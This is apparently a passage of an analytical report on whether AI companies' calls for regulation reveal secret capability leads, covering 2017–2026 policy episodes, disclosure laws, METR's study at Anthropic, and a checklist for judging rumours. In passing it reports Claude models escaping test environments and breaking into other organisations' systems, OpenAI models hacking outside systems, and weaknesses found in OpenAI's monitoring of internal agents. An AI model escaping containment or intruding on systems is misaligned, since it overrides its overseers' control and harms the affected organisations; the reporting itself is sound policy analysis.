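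At this hearing, Altman was unusually definite about what OpenAI had. He denied that GPT-5 was in training and said OpenAI had seen nothing that would make it afraid to train the next model. A suspicious listener could still have pointed to his answer about his worst fear. When another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, complained that Altman had not said what that fear was, Altman spoke of significant harm to the world, a reply that AI Impacts calls vague.

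Later evidence mostly supports him. GPT-4 was already public, and GPT-5 did not come out until August 2025, more than two years after the hearing. The Information, a technology news site, reported in October 2023 that OpenAI had been working on a more efficient model called Arrakis and had dropped it because it fell short of expectations. So OpenAI did have an undisclosed project around the time of the hearing.

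The research that led to o1 is more likely to have been secret. The press first reported on Q* six months after the hearing, and OpenAI may have had early results in May. However, OpenAI published some closely related work that month. *Let's Verify Step by Step* described how to train a model to judge each step of a mathematical solution instead of only the final answer. Nobody has produced evidence that OpenAI had a working model in May 2023 that was far better than GPT-4, so the testimony doesn't support the idea that calls for regulation reveal a hidden lead, though the reasoning research leaves some doubt.

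On May 30 the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement saying that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, as did hundreds of academics. Many people took the statement as a call for regulation, though it does not mention regulation.

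OpenAI had the best model in the world, GPT-4, and was already selling access to it. Google had announced three weeks earlier that it was training Gemini, which was roughly level with GPT-4 when it came out in December. Anthropic released Claude 2 in July, and it was generally weaker than GPT-4. Hassabis and Amodei were therefore warning of extinction while their companies were trying to catch up with a product anyone could buy, and their fear was probably not prompted by the best models they had in-house.

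### When OpenAI argued against new rules

OpenAI has also resisted regulation while it had a large lead, as in its private paper to the European Union in September 2022. GPT-4 did not prompt it to ask publicly for rules until February 2023.

California's SB 1047 would have made developers of the most expensive models write and follow a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. It did not require a licence, so in that respect it was less strict than what Altman had proposed to Congress. In August 2024 OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, to oppose it. Kwon argued that such rules should come from the federal government and that the bill would slow innovation and drive engineers out of California. Wiener replied that Kwon had not criticised any provision of the bill in his letter.

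Three weeks later OpenAI released a preview of o1 and published test results for the full version. On Anthropic's capability index, o1 is 12.5 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the best publicly available models when Kwon wrote. METR's figures for the index imply progress of about 15 points a year in 2024, so that lead equals about ten months of progress. This estimate is rough because the trend comes from Anthropic's models, not OpenAI's, but the lead is larger than any that either company disclosed in 2026.

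Anthropic and xAI, which as far as anyone knows had no model comparable to o1, were more supportive of the bill. Anthropic wrote that the benefits of the amended version probably outweighed its costs, and Musk, who by then ran xAI, said California should probably pass it. If executives asked for rules because they had seen a powerful unreleased model, OpenAI should have been the bill's strongest supporter.

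Altman had asked for federal rules and Kwon opposed state ones, so Kwon's letter did not flatly contradict Altman's testimony. Altman's return to the Senate in May 2025 was harder to reconcile with that testimony. According to The Washington Post, he said that requiring government approval before the release of powerful AI would be "disastrous" for the American lead. Two years earlier he had asked the Senate for an agency that licenses AI.

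OpenAI's best public model in May 2025 was o3, and its next major release, GPT-5, came out in August. In July the company announced that an experimental model had reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that it would not release a model that strong in mathematics for several months. OpenAI has not shown how good the experimental model was in May. Judging by the public evidence, the company's unreleased models were only months ahead of its public ones at the time of the testimony, which is not a large lead.

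OpenAI's models improved enormously between the two hearings, so Altman cannot have retreated because he had less to worry about. The politics had changed more. In January 2025, President Trump revoked President Biden's main order on AI, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a cheap reasoning model that many people in Washington took as a warning about falling behind.

Amodei asked for less in this period than he would later, though he did not reverse himself. By his account, Anthropic already suspected in 2023 and 2024 that AI might one day help people make biological weapons or act dangerously on its own. The company could not say what form these risks would take or how to test for them, and it feared that an early law would impose useless paperwork and miss the real danger. It therefore supported laws that made companies disclose their safety procedures and test results. The timing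 of a call for regulation can also be misleading because an executive may hold back a request for years while the rule would be hard to write, then make it when the danger has become public and specific.

### The three proposals of summer 2026

Over five weeks in the summer of 2026, Amodei, Altman and Hassabis each published a plan for regulating frontier models. All three wanted outsiders to test these models before release, and all three wanted the United States to lead, but Axios found that they disagreed about who should have the last word:

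- Amodei took the Federal Aviation Administration as his model. A federal agency could block a release from the first day.
- Hassabis preferred something like FINRA, the body through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves under federal supervision. The industry would pay for it, and its reviews would be voluntary at first but could later become a condition of selling a model.
- Altman proposed an international forum under American leadership, again comparing it with the IAEA. It would certify countries and companies, and those that failed to comply could lose access to frontier models and markets.

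Amodei's plan was the most detailed. It would require tests of every model trained with more than a set amount of computation, covering cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release only on those grounds, with protection against political favouritism. Companies would also have to report serious incidents promptly and protect their model weights.

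Altman called Hassabis's plan "thoughtful" and Musk called it "a good starting point", according to The Next Web's *AI's fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*.

Amodei based his case on Claude Mythos Preview, which he said proved "beyond doubt" that AI models had become tools of strategic importance. Anthropic had published its test results for that model in April. By the time of the proposals, it had also released a public model of the same class, and its earlier internal models had been only about three weeks ahead on the capability index. OpenAI was training GPT-6 Astra, which it released at the start of September. It also had the research model that led the attack on Hugging Face, which it disclosed in July.

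Unlike its two rivals, Google has not published figures for its unreleased models, so outsiders cannot tell whether Hassabis had a large lead in mind. The other two companies had no such lead when they made their proposals. All three men also had a public reason to write that summer, because the US government had just restricted one company's models and delayed another's.

### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

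Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday, September 12. Gibson (2026) reported in *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* that the leaders of some of the largest AI companies had joined the call within two days. Karpf wrote that Altman and Musk both responded favourably.

In the essay, Amodei proposes three steps. Anthropic took the first by itself when it promised to admit embedded evaluators, whom Amodei compares to the supervisors that bank regulators place among a bank's employees. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, though some of this coordination would be legally difficult without government support. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

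Amodei also says he did not support a pause in 2023 because the models of that time could not deceive, cheat or act in the world coherently enough for researchers to learn much from them. He compares studying their alignment to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks an extra year or two of studying current models would be worthwhile.

His most alarming forecast is that within six to twelve months, he worries, a swarm of misbehaving agents could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The forecast is based on an attack that had already happened and the recent rate of improvement. A reader with only public information could have made the same forecast, though perhaps with less confidence in the rate.

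Anthropic did have a stronger model than its customers had when the essay appeared in September, but the gap was normal. By the company's own index, the internal model it later listed for that month was about two months ahead of Opus 5.5, its best public model at the time. Anthropic published the figure on December 4, twelve weeks after the essay. Karpf pointed out at the time that Anthropic was visibly winning the race and preparing to sell shares, so readers could see that the company was ahead without assuming a hidden lead.

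On September 29 the heads or senior representatives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reproduces most of the document. Each company that trains or deploys frontier models commits itself to four layers of control:

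1. Monitoring of its models' abilities and alignment during training and use, covering cyberattacks, biological and chemical threats, and attempts by the models to break into other systems.
2. An internal team that checks whether the monitoring works and sees that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator who makes the same check.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors that receives reports from everyone involved.

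The companies also agreed to meet regularly to update their standards. On legislation, the accord states only that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time. Trump called the accord morally binding, but Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* that it created no new legal duties. Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start". Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, treated the matter as settled.

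The accord is hard to score because it is closer to a substitute for regulation than to a request for it. The signatories had unreleased models. One week later OpenAI posted hundreds of mathematics manuscripts written by an unreleased model, and it must have had some form of that model when its president signed. But Nvidia's Jensen Huang and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, who had argued that summer for wide access to powerful AI, signed the same text as Amodei. Because people with such different views and models all signed it, the accord is weak evidence of what any of them had seen.

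That month, the companies had been hiding bad behaviour more than ability. Mascellino connects the clause about breaking into other systems with a series of disclosures. Anthropic had reported four cases in which Claude models got out of a test environment onto the internet and entered other organisations' systems without permission, and Meta and OpenAI had also reported incidents. Basu writes that on the day of the signing, The New York Times revealed that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Anyone who suspected that summer that OpenAI was hiding something alarming would have been right, but the dismissed warnings did not mean that its research was further ahead than the public knew.

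### OpenAI's proposal of November 2026

OpenAI's request for common limits came in two posts. Pachocki published the first, on perplexity, on November 22, and *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (Stanciuc, 2026) presented it as a proposal for the whole industry. In the second, quoted by Don't Worry About the Vase, Altman said that the companies had already promised in the accord to set standards and that perplexity could help them do so.

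On November 30, Altman and Brockman said that OpenAI wants to keep building smarter AI but limit how much smarter than people superintelligence may become, so that people keep control of their future. Constantin (2026) explained in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that companies would agree on a limit and would have to put safeguards in place before each further increase.

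Amodei's second essay, also from November, is more detailed about what a law should contain. It lists risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, speed limits to stop AI from completely taking over its own development, and a general power to control how fast frontier AI advances.

OpenAI's unreleased model was roughly two months ahead of its public one, so its November 30 proposal is another call for regulation that did not accompany a large hidden lead. But on December 5, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that they had discovered cryptographic weaknesses. They had told the US government first, so both companies may well have known of the weaknesses by November 30. If so, OpenAI asked for limits while keeping an alarming discovery secret, much as people suspect.

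This case still counts as a miss because the discovery did not require a large lead. Also, nothing in a general request to limit superintelligence would have led a listener to guess that the secret was about cryptography.

### How much ten cases can show

There are seven calls for regulation, leaving out the accord and counting the three summer proposals as one because they responded to the same events. One of the seven coincided with a large lead. OpenAI argued against new rules on three other occasions, and it had a large lead on two of them. A large lead was therefore less common among the calls for regulation than among the refusals.

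Taken literally, these numbers make a call for regulation evidence against a large lead. Companies with a large lead called for regulation in one of three cases, while companies without such a lead did so in six of seven. The likelihood ratio is about 0.4, so hearing a call would lower a 10% probability of a large lead to about 4%.

That figure is unreliable. If the three large leads were distributed at random among the ten cases, at least two would fall among the three refusals 18% of the time. The cases are also not independent, since most involve OpenAI and many involve Altman personally. Counting the November 2026 proposal as a hit instead of a miss, because of the cryptography, would raise the ratio to 0.6.

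The threshold for what counts as a lead matters even more. If any stronger unreleased model counted, nearly every call would be a hit, but so would nearly every refusal, and the ratio would be close to 1. If a lead had to be at least two years long, none of the ten cases would qualify. Someone who chose the threshold after seeing the results could therefore reach almost any conclusion they wanted.

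Hindsight also affects which cases are on the list. People remember Musk's speech and Altman's testimony because they were dramatic, and forget the many routine statements in which companies say they welcome sensible rules. A fair sample would include all those statements and every month in which a company had a strong model and said nothing. Researchers cannot draw one because they do not know what the companies had in most months. Some cases now counted as misses may also become hits if more information comes out, though this is less likely for 2017, after nine years and a lawsuit, than for the proposals of 2026.

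The record refutes the claim that people call for regulation only after seeing something alarming in secret. Two of the best-documented calls, in May 2023, came from people whose companies had no known model much better than the one on sale. The record also refutes the claim that a company with a powerful secret will ask for rules. It is too thin to show whether a call for regulation should make a listener modestly more or less suspicious.

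Unlike earlier calls for regulation, those of late 2026 came with published figures. In May 2023, senators had only Altman's word that OpenAI was not training GPT-5. In November 2026, OpenAI published a comparison of its unreleased model with its public one eight days before Altman and Brockman asked for limits. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thanked OpenAI for sharing more than Anthropic had, and the blog Don't Worry About the Vase called on Anthropic and Google to follow. Anthropic did so within two weeks.

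However, Anthropic published its figures months after its first call for regulation, and the cryptographic discovery did not show up in any chart of losses or index scores. The disclosures make a large hidden lead in general ability less likely at OpenAI and Anthropic. They are much weaker evidence about a single dangerous skill, and they provide no evidence about Google.

| Date | Position taken | Best public system | What the company had | When the public learned | Score |
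|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Musk asks for an AI regulator | AlphaGo | OpenAI's Dota 2 player; at DeepMind, AlphaGo Zero | August and October 2017 | Miss |
| September 2022 | OpenAI privately asks the EU for lighter rules | GPT-3 family | GPT-4, newly pretrained | March 2023 | Silence |
| February 2023 | OpenAI asks for audits and government insight into training | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | March 2023 | Hit |
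| May 16, 2023 | Altman asks for a licensing agency | GPT-4 | Possibly early reasoning research | November 2023 (press), September 2024 (o1) | Miss |
| May 30, 2023 | Altman, Amodei and Hassabis sign the extinction statement | GPT-4 | Gemini in training; Claude 2 | December and July 2023 | Miss |
| August 2024 | OpenAI opposes SB 1047 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o | o1, about ten months ahead | September 2024 | Silence |
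| May 2025 | Altman opposes approval before release | o3 | GPT-5 in development | August 2025 | No call, no large lead |
| Summer 2026 | Amodei, Hassabis and Altman propose regulators | Fable 5, GPT-5.6 | GPT-6 Astra in training; Google unknown | September 2026 | Miss |
| September 12, 2026 | Amodei asks for slower progress | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | Anthropic model about two months ahead | December 4, 2026 | Miss |
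| September 29, 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Astra | The same Anthropic model; OpenAI's mathematics model | December and October 2026 | Not counted |
| November 2026 | OpenAI asks for common limits | Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI model about two months ahead; perhaps the cryptographic discovery | November 22 and December 5, 2026 | Miss, disputable |

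## How outsiders find out what companies have

OpenAI and Anthropic chose to publish the losses of their unreleased models in late 2026, and they could stop at any time. Outsiders also learn about internal models from legal filings, invited evaluators and staff, but much of what the companies hand over never reaches the public.

### What the law makes companies report

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires companies to report on models they use only internally. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses the risk of a catastrophe from using its models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. It must review these assessments before it releases a model or uses it "extensively" inside the company. Every quarter, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of the risks from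 internal use. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has nearly the same rules as California but allows only 72 hours for most incident reports. It also requires large developers to register with a state office, which California does not, and to renew the registration every two years.

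Very little of this information reaches the public. SB 53 exempts the quarterly summaries from public records requests, and a company must publish a report on a particular model only when it makes that model available to others. Officials may not learn how advanced an internal model is either, because the law requires companies to report on catastrophic risk but not on how far the model is ahead of public ones.

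The EU's AI Act covers systems that a company puts into service "for own use". Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, read this as including most internal deployment in the EU. The Act exempts systems built only for scientific research, but they don't think a company could use that exemption for AI that speeds up its commercial model development. A voluntary code of practice sets out the duties for the most capable models. It requires a detailed report, with test results, when a company puts a model on the market. For a model that stays inside the company, regulators mainly get a general description of the company's safety procedures, plus a report if something goes seriously wrong.

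Kwon and Casper compared these rules and a proposed US federal law as they stood in January 2026, and found three gaps in how they cover internal deployment.

It's often unclear whether a rule applies. Neither state law defines "extensive" internal use. Anthropic has said that its staff used the unreleased Model 2 "heavily", which most people would call extensive, but a company that gave a model to one small research team could argue that its use wasn't extensive. The federal bill would define deployment as giving access to someone outside the company, so its ban on deploying a model that breaks the rules would never apply to a model used only inside the company.

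The rules are also written as if a model stays much the same between assessments. A product has versions, and customers complain if it changes too often, but a company can retrain an internal model every day and connect it to new tools. Kwon and Casper give the example of a system assessed in January that changes daily throughout February. By March it may be much more capable, but the company need not have updated its disclosures if it judged each change too small to matter. The next quarterly summary might not mention the improvement either.

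Regulators know only what companies tell them. People who use a public model write about its abilities and faults, but an internal model has no outside users to do this. The state laws require summaries but not the underlying test data, and they give officials no independent way to check the summaries. The federal bill would let officials demand code, training data and model weights, but only from companies they already know to ask. New York's register will help identify those companies, but not their models. By contrast, US nuclear regulators keep inspectors at power plants, and drug companies must submit their trial plans before testing a medicine on people.

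Anthropic's December 2026 disclosure about training costs pointed to another gap. SB 53 counts a model as a frontier model only if its training took more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and most of that year's Claude models took less. A company that has trained one model above that threshold remains a frontier developer, but its quarterly summaries could omit a very capable internal model that falls below it. The gap is smaller in the EU, which presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

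### What Anthropic told investors

Before Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026, securities law required it to publish a prospectus. A company can often leave its product plans out of this document, but investors can sue if its statements there are false or misleading. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI" in its Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules. Anthropic reaches this threshold when its models improve at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and automation is a plausible cause.

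The quoted passage is about the speed of research and does not name any unreleased model. Investors can learn from it that the next models may arrive sooner than they would expect from past progress. But "may imminently" leaves open whether Anthropic was close to the threshold or already past it. Cotra concluded that Anthropic had probably crossed it, based on an outside study published the same week.

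### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The evaluator METR carried out that study. Between August 12 and October 29, 2026, it had several people working at Anthropic, together equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and the use of AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic did not pay METR but gave it free use of its models, mostly for analysing the data.

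METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models and the dates when most Anthropic employees got access to them. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR did not ask to try the models itself. It therefore relied on Anthropic's measurements of what they could do.

Most of METR's team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast in October 2026 as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. This covers only well-specified tasks, where software or a language model can grade the results. METR was very uncertain and would not have been surprised by a rate 1.3 or 3 times the old one.

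Part of the evidence was Anthropic's capability index, AECI. Scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). That interval reflects only the uncertainty in each model's score. With other assumptions, such as about how task difficulty is distributed, METR got values from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of these versions fitted the data about equally well. When it included other developers' models, it got 1.4. Anthropic may have underestimated its older models, which would exaggerate the acceleration, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

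Including the latest unreleased models raised the estimate to 1.9, from the 1.7 that Anthropic had given in a system card for one of its Haiku models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that someone who looked only at public models could argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that progress had otherwise continued at its old speed. The unreleased models make that harder to argue. In this case, outsiders were missing evidence about the trend as well as about individual models.

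METR was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused the acceleration. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, although other factors probably played a large part in late 2025. Anthropic staff disagreed about AI's share. One researcher told METR that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to program and now tried far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR also heard that AI could not yet make major contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life".

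In informal polls on the company's messaging system, staff estimated on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, shows how a twelvefold gain could be consistent with only a doubling of progress.

In Cotra's calculation, a model's capability depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If compute keeps growing at its old rate, the methods have to improve roughly two to three times as fast as before for overall progress to double. Finding better methods takes researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If the two matter equally and the computing power is fixed, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, so doubling it takes four times the labour and tripling it takes nine times. Good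 ideas also become harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so Cotra puts the speed-up needed now at about tenfold. The figure is very uncertain, but it suggests that the staff's estimate is at least possible.

Readers cannot check METR's main conclusion in the same way. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from the report, and METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence the team found most informative, including estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic said it removed confidential details that might help its competitors move faster. That is plausible, since a competitor could save months by learning which methods worked, but a company could also give that reason for withholding embarrassing evidence.

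METR had kept the right to say that material was redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It listed the kinds of evidence it could not describe, and admitted that readers have to trust its judgment more than would be ideal. It acknowledged that much of the hidden evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Someone who saw all of it might therefore still disagree with METR.

There are still reasons to trust METR, which has criticised Anthropic in public. In May, METR (2026) found that the company's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the report relied on a small staff survey with poorly designed questions. However, METR depends on companies for access and said it could lose some in future if it criticised redactions. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and a colleague without that conflict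 reviewed the member's work.

The study also shows how wrong informed outsiders can be about the pace of research. According to Mowshowitz, METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. But six weeks before METR's report, Anthropic had already published an estimate of 1.5 times or more in the system card for Opus 5.5.

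### What the public version of a risk report left out

METR also compared the public and private versions of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report. In the public version, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall."

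Using figures from the private version of the report, METR calculated that one leading indicator pointed to a speed-up of 1.97 times. It thought "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Overall, METR judged that the public report understated the acceleration, according to Chan and Huamani's *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026).

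The difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the uncertainty in either figure. The difference matters because the policy's threshold is 2, and a reader of the public version would have thought Anthropic was safely below it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models the company had on July 15 posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

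Anthropic's public statement was literally consistent with its private estimate. The company had also warned in public that it was less confident than before, because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to measure further gains, as Benzinga (2026) reported in August. The public version therefore left out some of Anthropic's doubt about a speed-up it had openly acknowledged. But this omission made the company look further from its own threshold than it privately believed it might be, and outsiders could not have known this without the private version.

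### What companies choose to measure

Companies also publish figures about their own research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reported that the company's engineers were contributing eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in earlier years. Anthropic warned that this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures the quantity of code, not its quality. METR researcher Kwa (2026) calculated that if the new code is as good as the old, coding agents alone must have more than doubled a researcher's effective output, though some of Kwa's colleagues disagree.

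Anthropic repeatedly asks new models to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Tom's Hardware cautioned that nobody had audited these figures and that they appeared days after Anthropic filed to go public, when a company has good reason to look impressive.

Companies' reports of their staff's productivity are even harder to interpret. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* examines what Anthropic meant by a reported fourfold gain. In the strongest sense, AI would be as useful to the company as if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's models had achieved this. A company could honestly report a fourfold gain in a weaker sense, and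 outsiders would not know which sense it meant.

In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed three measures that every frontier company could publish: how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Anthropic also gave its own figures. A post on a Korean developers' forum, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), highlights the figure that Claude was leading 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development. The post also points out that these measures describe how a company makes its models, whereas ordinary tests measure what finished models can do.

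Outsiders have little independent evidence about companies' computing power. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic dropped this check midway through the study, before METR had reached any conclusion, so the public still has only the company's own account.

In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". In *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026), it estimated that in October its agents had completed without help 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The October success rate was 79% for monitoring training runs but 25% for writing the code that serves models to users.

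OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so they don't show which company is ahead. OpenAI counts completed tasks of a certain length among those its staff gave to agents, while Anthropic estimates the share of research that Claude leads. OpenAI's figure might also understate progress if staff hand over harder tasks as agents improve, or overstate it if they learn to pick tasks that suit the agents. Changes in one company's figures are more informative than comparisons between companies, provided that the company keeps the same definition and continues to publish unwelcome results.

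### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators could check such figures. Anthropic plans to admit people from several independent organisations and give them access similar to what its own risk assessment teams have. They would verify safety practices, report incidents and monitor measures such as those the company published in September. Amodei named METR as a suitable organisation, and Altman also supported the idea.

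An evaluator who stays at a company could follow an internal model as it changes, which isn't possible from a quarterly summary. A short visit is of limited use even when evaluators find something. Bot Mutiny reports that METR and Redwood Research spent three weeks examining how OpenAI monitors its internal AI agents and found weaknesses in the system as it existed up to July 21, 2026. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working systems, but METR has not verified this.

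How much the public learns will depend largely on the evaluators' contracts with companies. If a company can redact whatever it likes, evaluators may know exactly how far ahead it is and be unable to tell anyone. It would help if evaluators could always publish a few agreed figures, such as the index score of the best internal model and the date staff first used it. These figures would do little to help competitors copy the company's methods. Evaluators could also criticize a company more safely if it could not end their access at will, just as a bank cannot dismiss its supervisor.

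Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, and wants legislators to see METR's full report. With a subpoena, the company would no longer decide who sees the evidence. Congress might still have to keep much of it confidential, so the public would be trusting legislators as well as METR.

### Staff who speak up

Employees can reveal what a company would leave out of its reports, but in 2024 OpenAI's departure agreements discouraged this. Departing staff had to promise not to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. After the terms became public that May, OpenAI dropped them and released most former employees from their promises.

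In June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They wrote that AI companies had a great deal of non-public information about their systems' abilities and risks, and little obligation to share it with governments. Ordinary whistleblower laws offered little help, because they mostly protect people who report illegal acts, and few laws then covered the risks that worried the signatories. They asked companies to stop punishing criticism, to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent organisation, and not to retaliate against people who went public after other routes had failed. Six of the thirteen signed anonymously, including all four who still worked at OpenAI.

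SB 53 gave some AI company employees part of the protection they wanted. It forbids large developers from retaliating against certain employees who tell the authorities about a serious danger or a breach of the law. The companies must also provide an anonymous internal channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports a concern. But as Kwon and Casper note, the protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. A researcher who works on pretraining and notices a sudden leap in ability might not qualify. The RAISE Act has no equivalent protection. The EU's AI Office has accepted anonymous reports about breaches of the AI Act since November 2025.

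These protections cover reporting danger or lawbreaking to officials. An employee who just thinks the public should know that an internal model is six months ahead would have to leak the information and accept the consequences. In April 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI had fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information.

Leaks tend to reveal that something exists without showing how good it is. The first reports on Q* in 2023 described a model that could solve school-level mathematics problems. Some readers saw it as a threat to humanity, and others dismissed it as trivial. Outsiders couldn't see how much the research had achieved until OpenAI published o1's test results.

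## How to judge a claim of hidden progress

Rumours, anonymous briefings and company statements usually reach the public before any test results do, so a reader has to decide how much to believe with little to go on. It helps to take the same steps in the same order every time:

1. Restate the claim so that somebody could measure it. "They have something terrifying" might refer to a high index score, a new training method or bad behaviour in tests. A claimed lead needs a unit, such as months or index points.
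2. Ask what access the source has and what it would lose by being wrong. Someone who has used a model knows more than someone who has heard about it, and a named expert risks a reputation that an anonymous source does not.
3. Look for confirmation from people who got their information somewhere else. Ten articles that cite the same report count as one piece of evidence.
4. Check physical feasibility. A lead of years in general ability would take a great many chips and people, while a single mathematical discovery might take very few.
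5. List what else should be visible if the claim were true, such as unusual spending, official warnings or delayed products, and look for it.
6. Compare the claim with the usual delay. The best internal models of late 2026 are two to six months ahead of public ones, so a lead of that size needs no special explanation.
7. Name a date by which someone should have confirmed the claim, and drop it if nobody has. Without a date, a believer can always answer that the proof is still secret.

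A reader can reject a physically impossible claim, however good its source. The other steps only make a claim more or less likely.

### The Q* reports of November 2023

Five days after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, Reuters reported that several company researchers had written to the board about a discovery they said could threaten humanity. Reuters had not seen the letter and could not verify what the system, called Q*, was able to do. One of its sources said that Q*, given vast computing power, could solve some math problems at the level of schoolchildren.

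Nobody explained how Q* might threaten humanity, and the only claim about it that anyone could have measured was the remark about school mathematics. That remark did not show that OpenAI was ahead of publicly available models. GPT-4, public since March, already solved 92% of a well-known set of school-level problems. If Q* impressed OpenAI's researchers, it was probably because of its method or its rate of improvement.

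The Information reported the same day on a breakthrough at OpenAI that had excited some staff and worried others, so there was decent evidence that the project existed. The evidence for the letter was weaker, because a source told The Verge that the board had never received one. Other public facts also fitted badly with the alarming version of the story. The board agreed to Altman's return within a week, and nearly all of the company's staff threatened to resign unless he came back. Both would be very unlikely if the board had removed him to protect humanity.

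In March 2024 OpenAI published the conclusions of a law firm's review, which traced Altman's dismissal to a loss of trust between him and the board, not to worries about safety or the pace of research. The research was real, however, and if Buck and Anders are right, Q* became o1, which averaged 74% on a difficult mathematics exam for high-school students, compared with 12% for GPT-4o. OpenAI rated the preview version of o1 a medium risk under its own safety rules and sold it to the public.

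Q* also shows why a deadline should allow extra time. In November 2023, the best guide to the usual delay was GPT-4, which OpenAI had released about seven months after pretraining it. A reader who gave Q* seven months would have dropped the claim in June 2024, less than three months before o1 appeared. Dropping a claim should therefore mean returning to one's earlier view, not concluding that the claim was false.

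### Eight months of progress in two

The argument about Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026 started from published numbers. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an essay on a forecasting blog, compared the model with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released two months earlier. It took scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and 161 for Mythos Preview from Anthropic's chart of the company's capability index. The index had been rising by 15.7 points a year, so the eight-point gain would normally have taken about six months.

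The eight months in the title come from a different calculation. Anthropic had fitted one straight line to the scores up to Opus 4.6 and a steeper one from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview. The second line rose 4.28 times as fast, and 4.28 times two months is 8.6 months. The author noticed that the two results differed and suspected an error in reading the chart.

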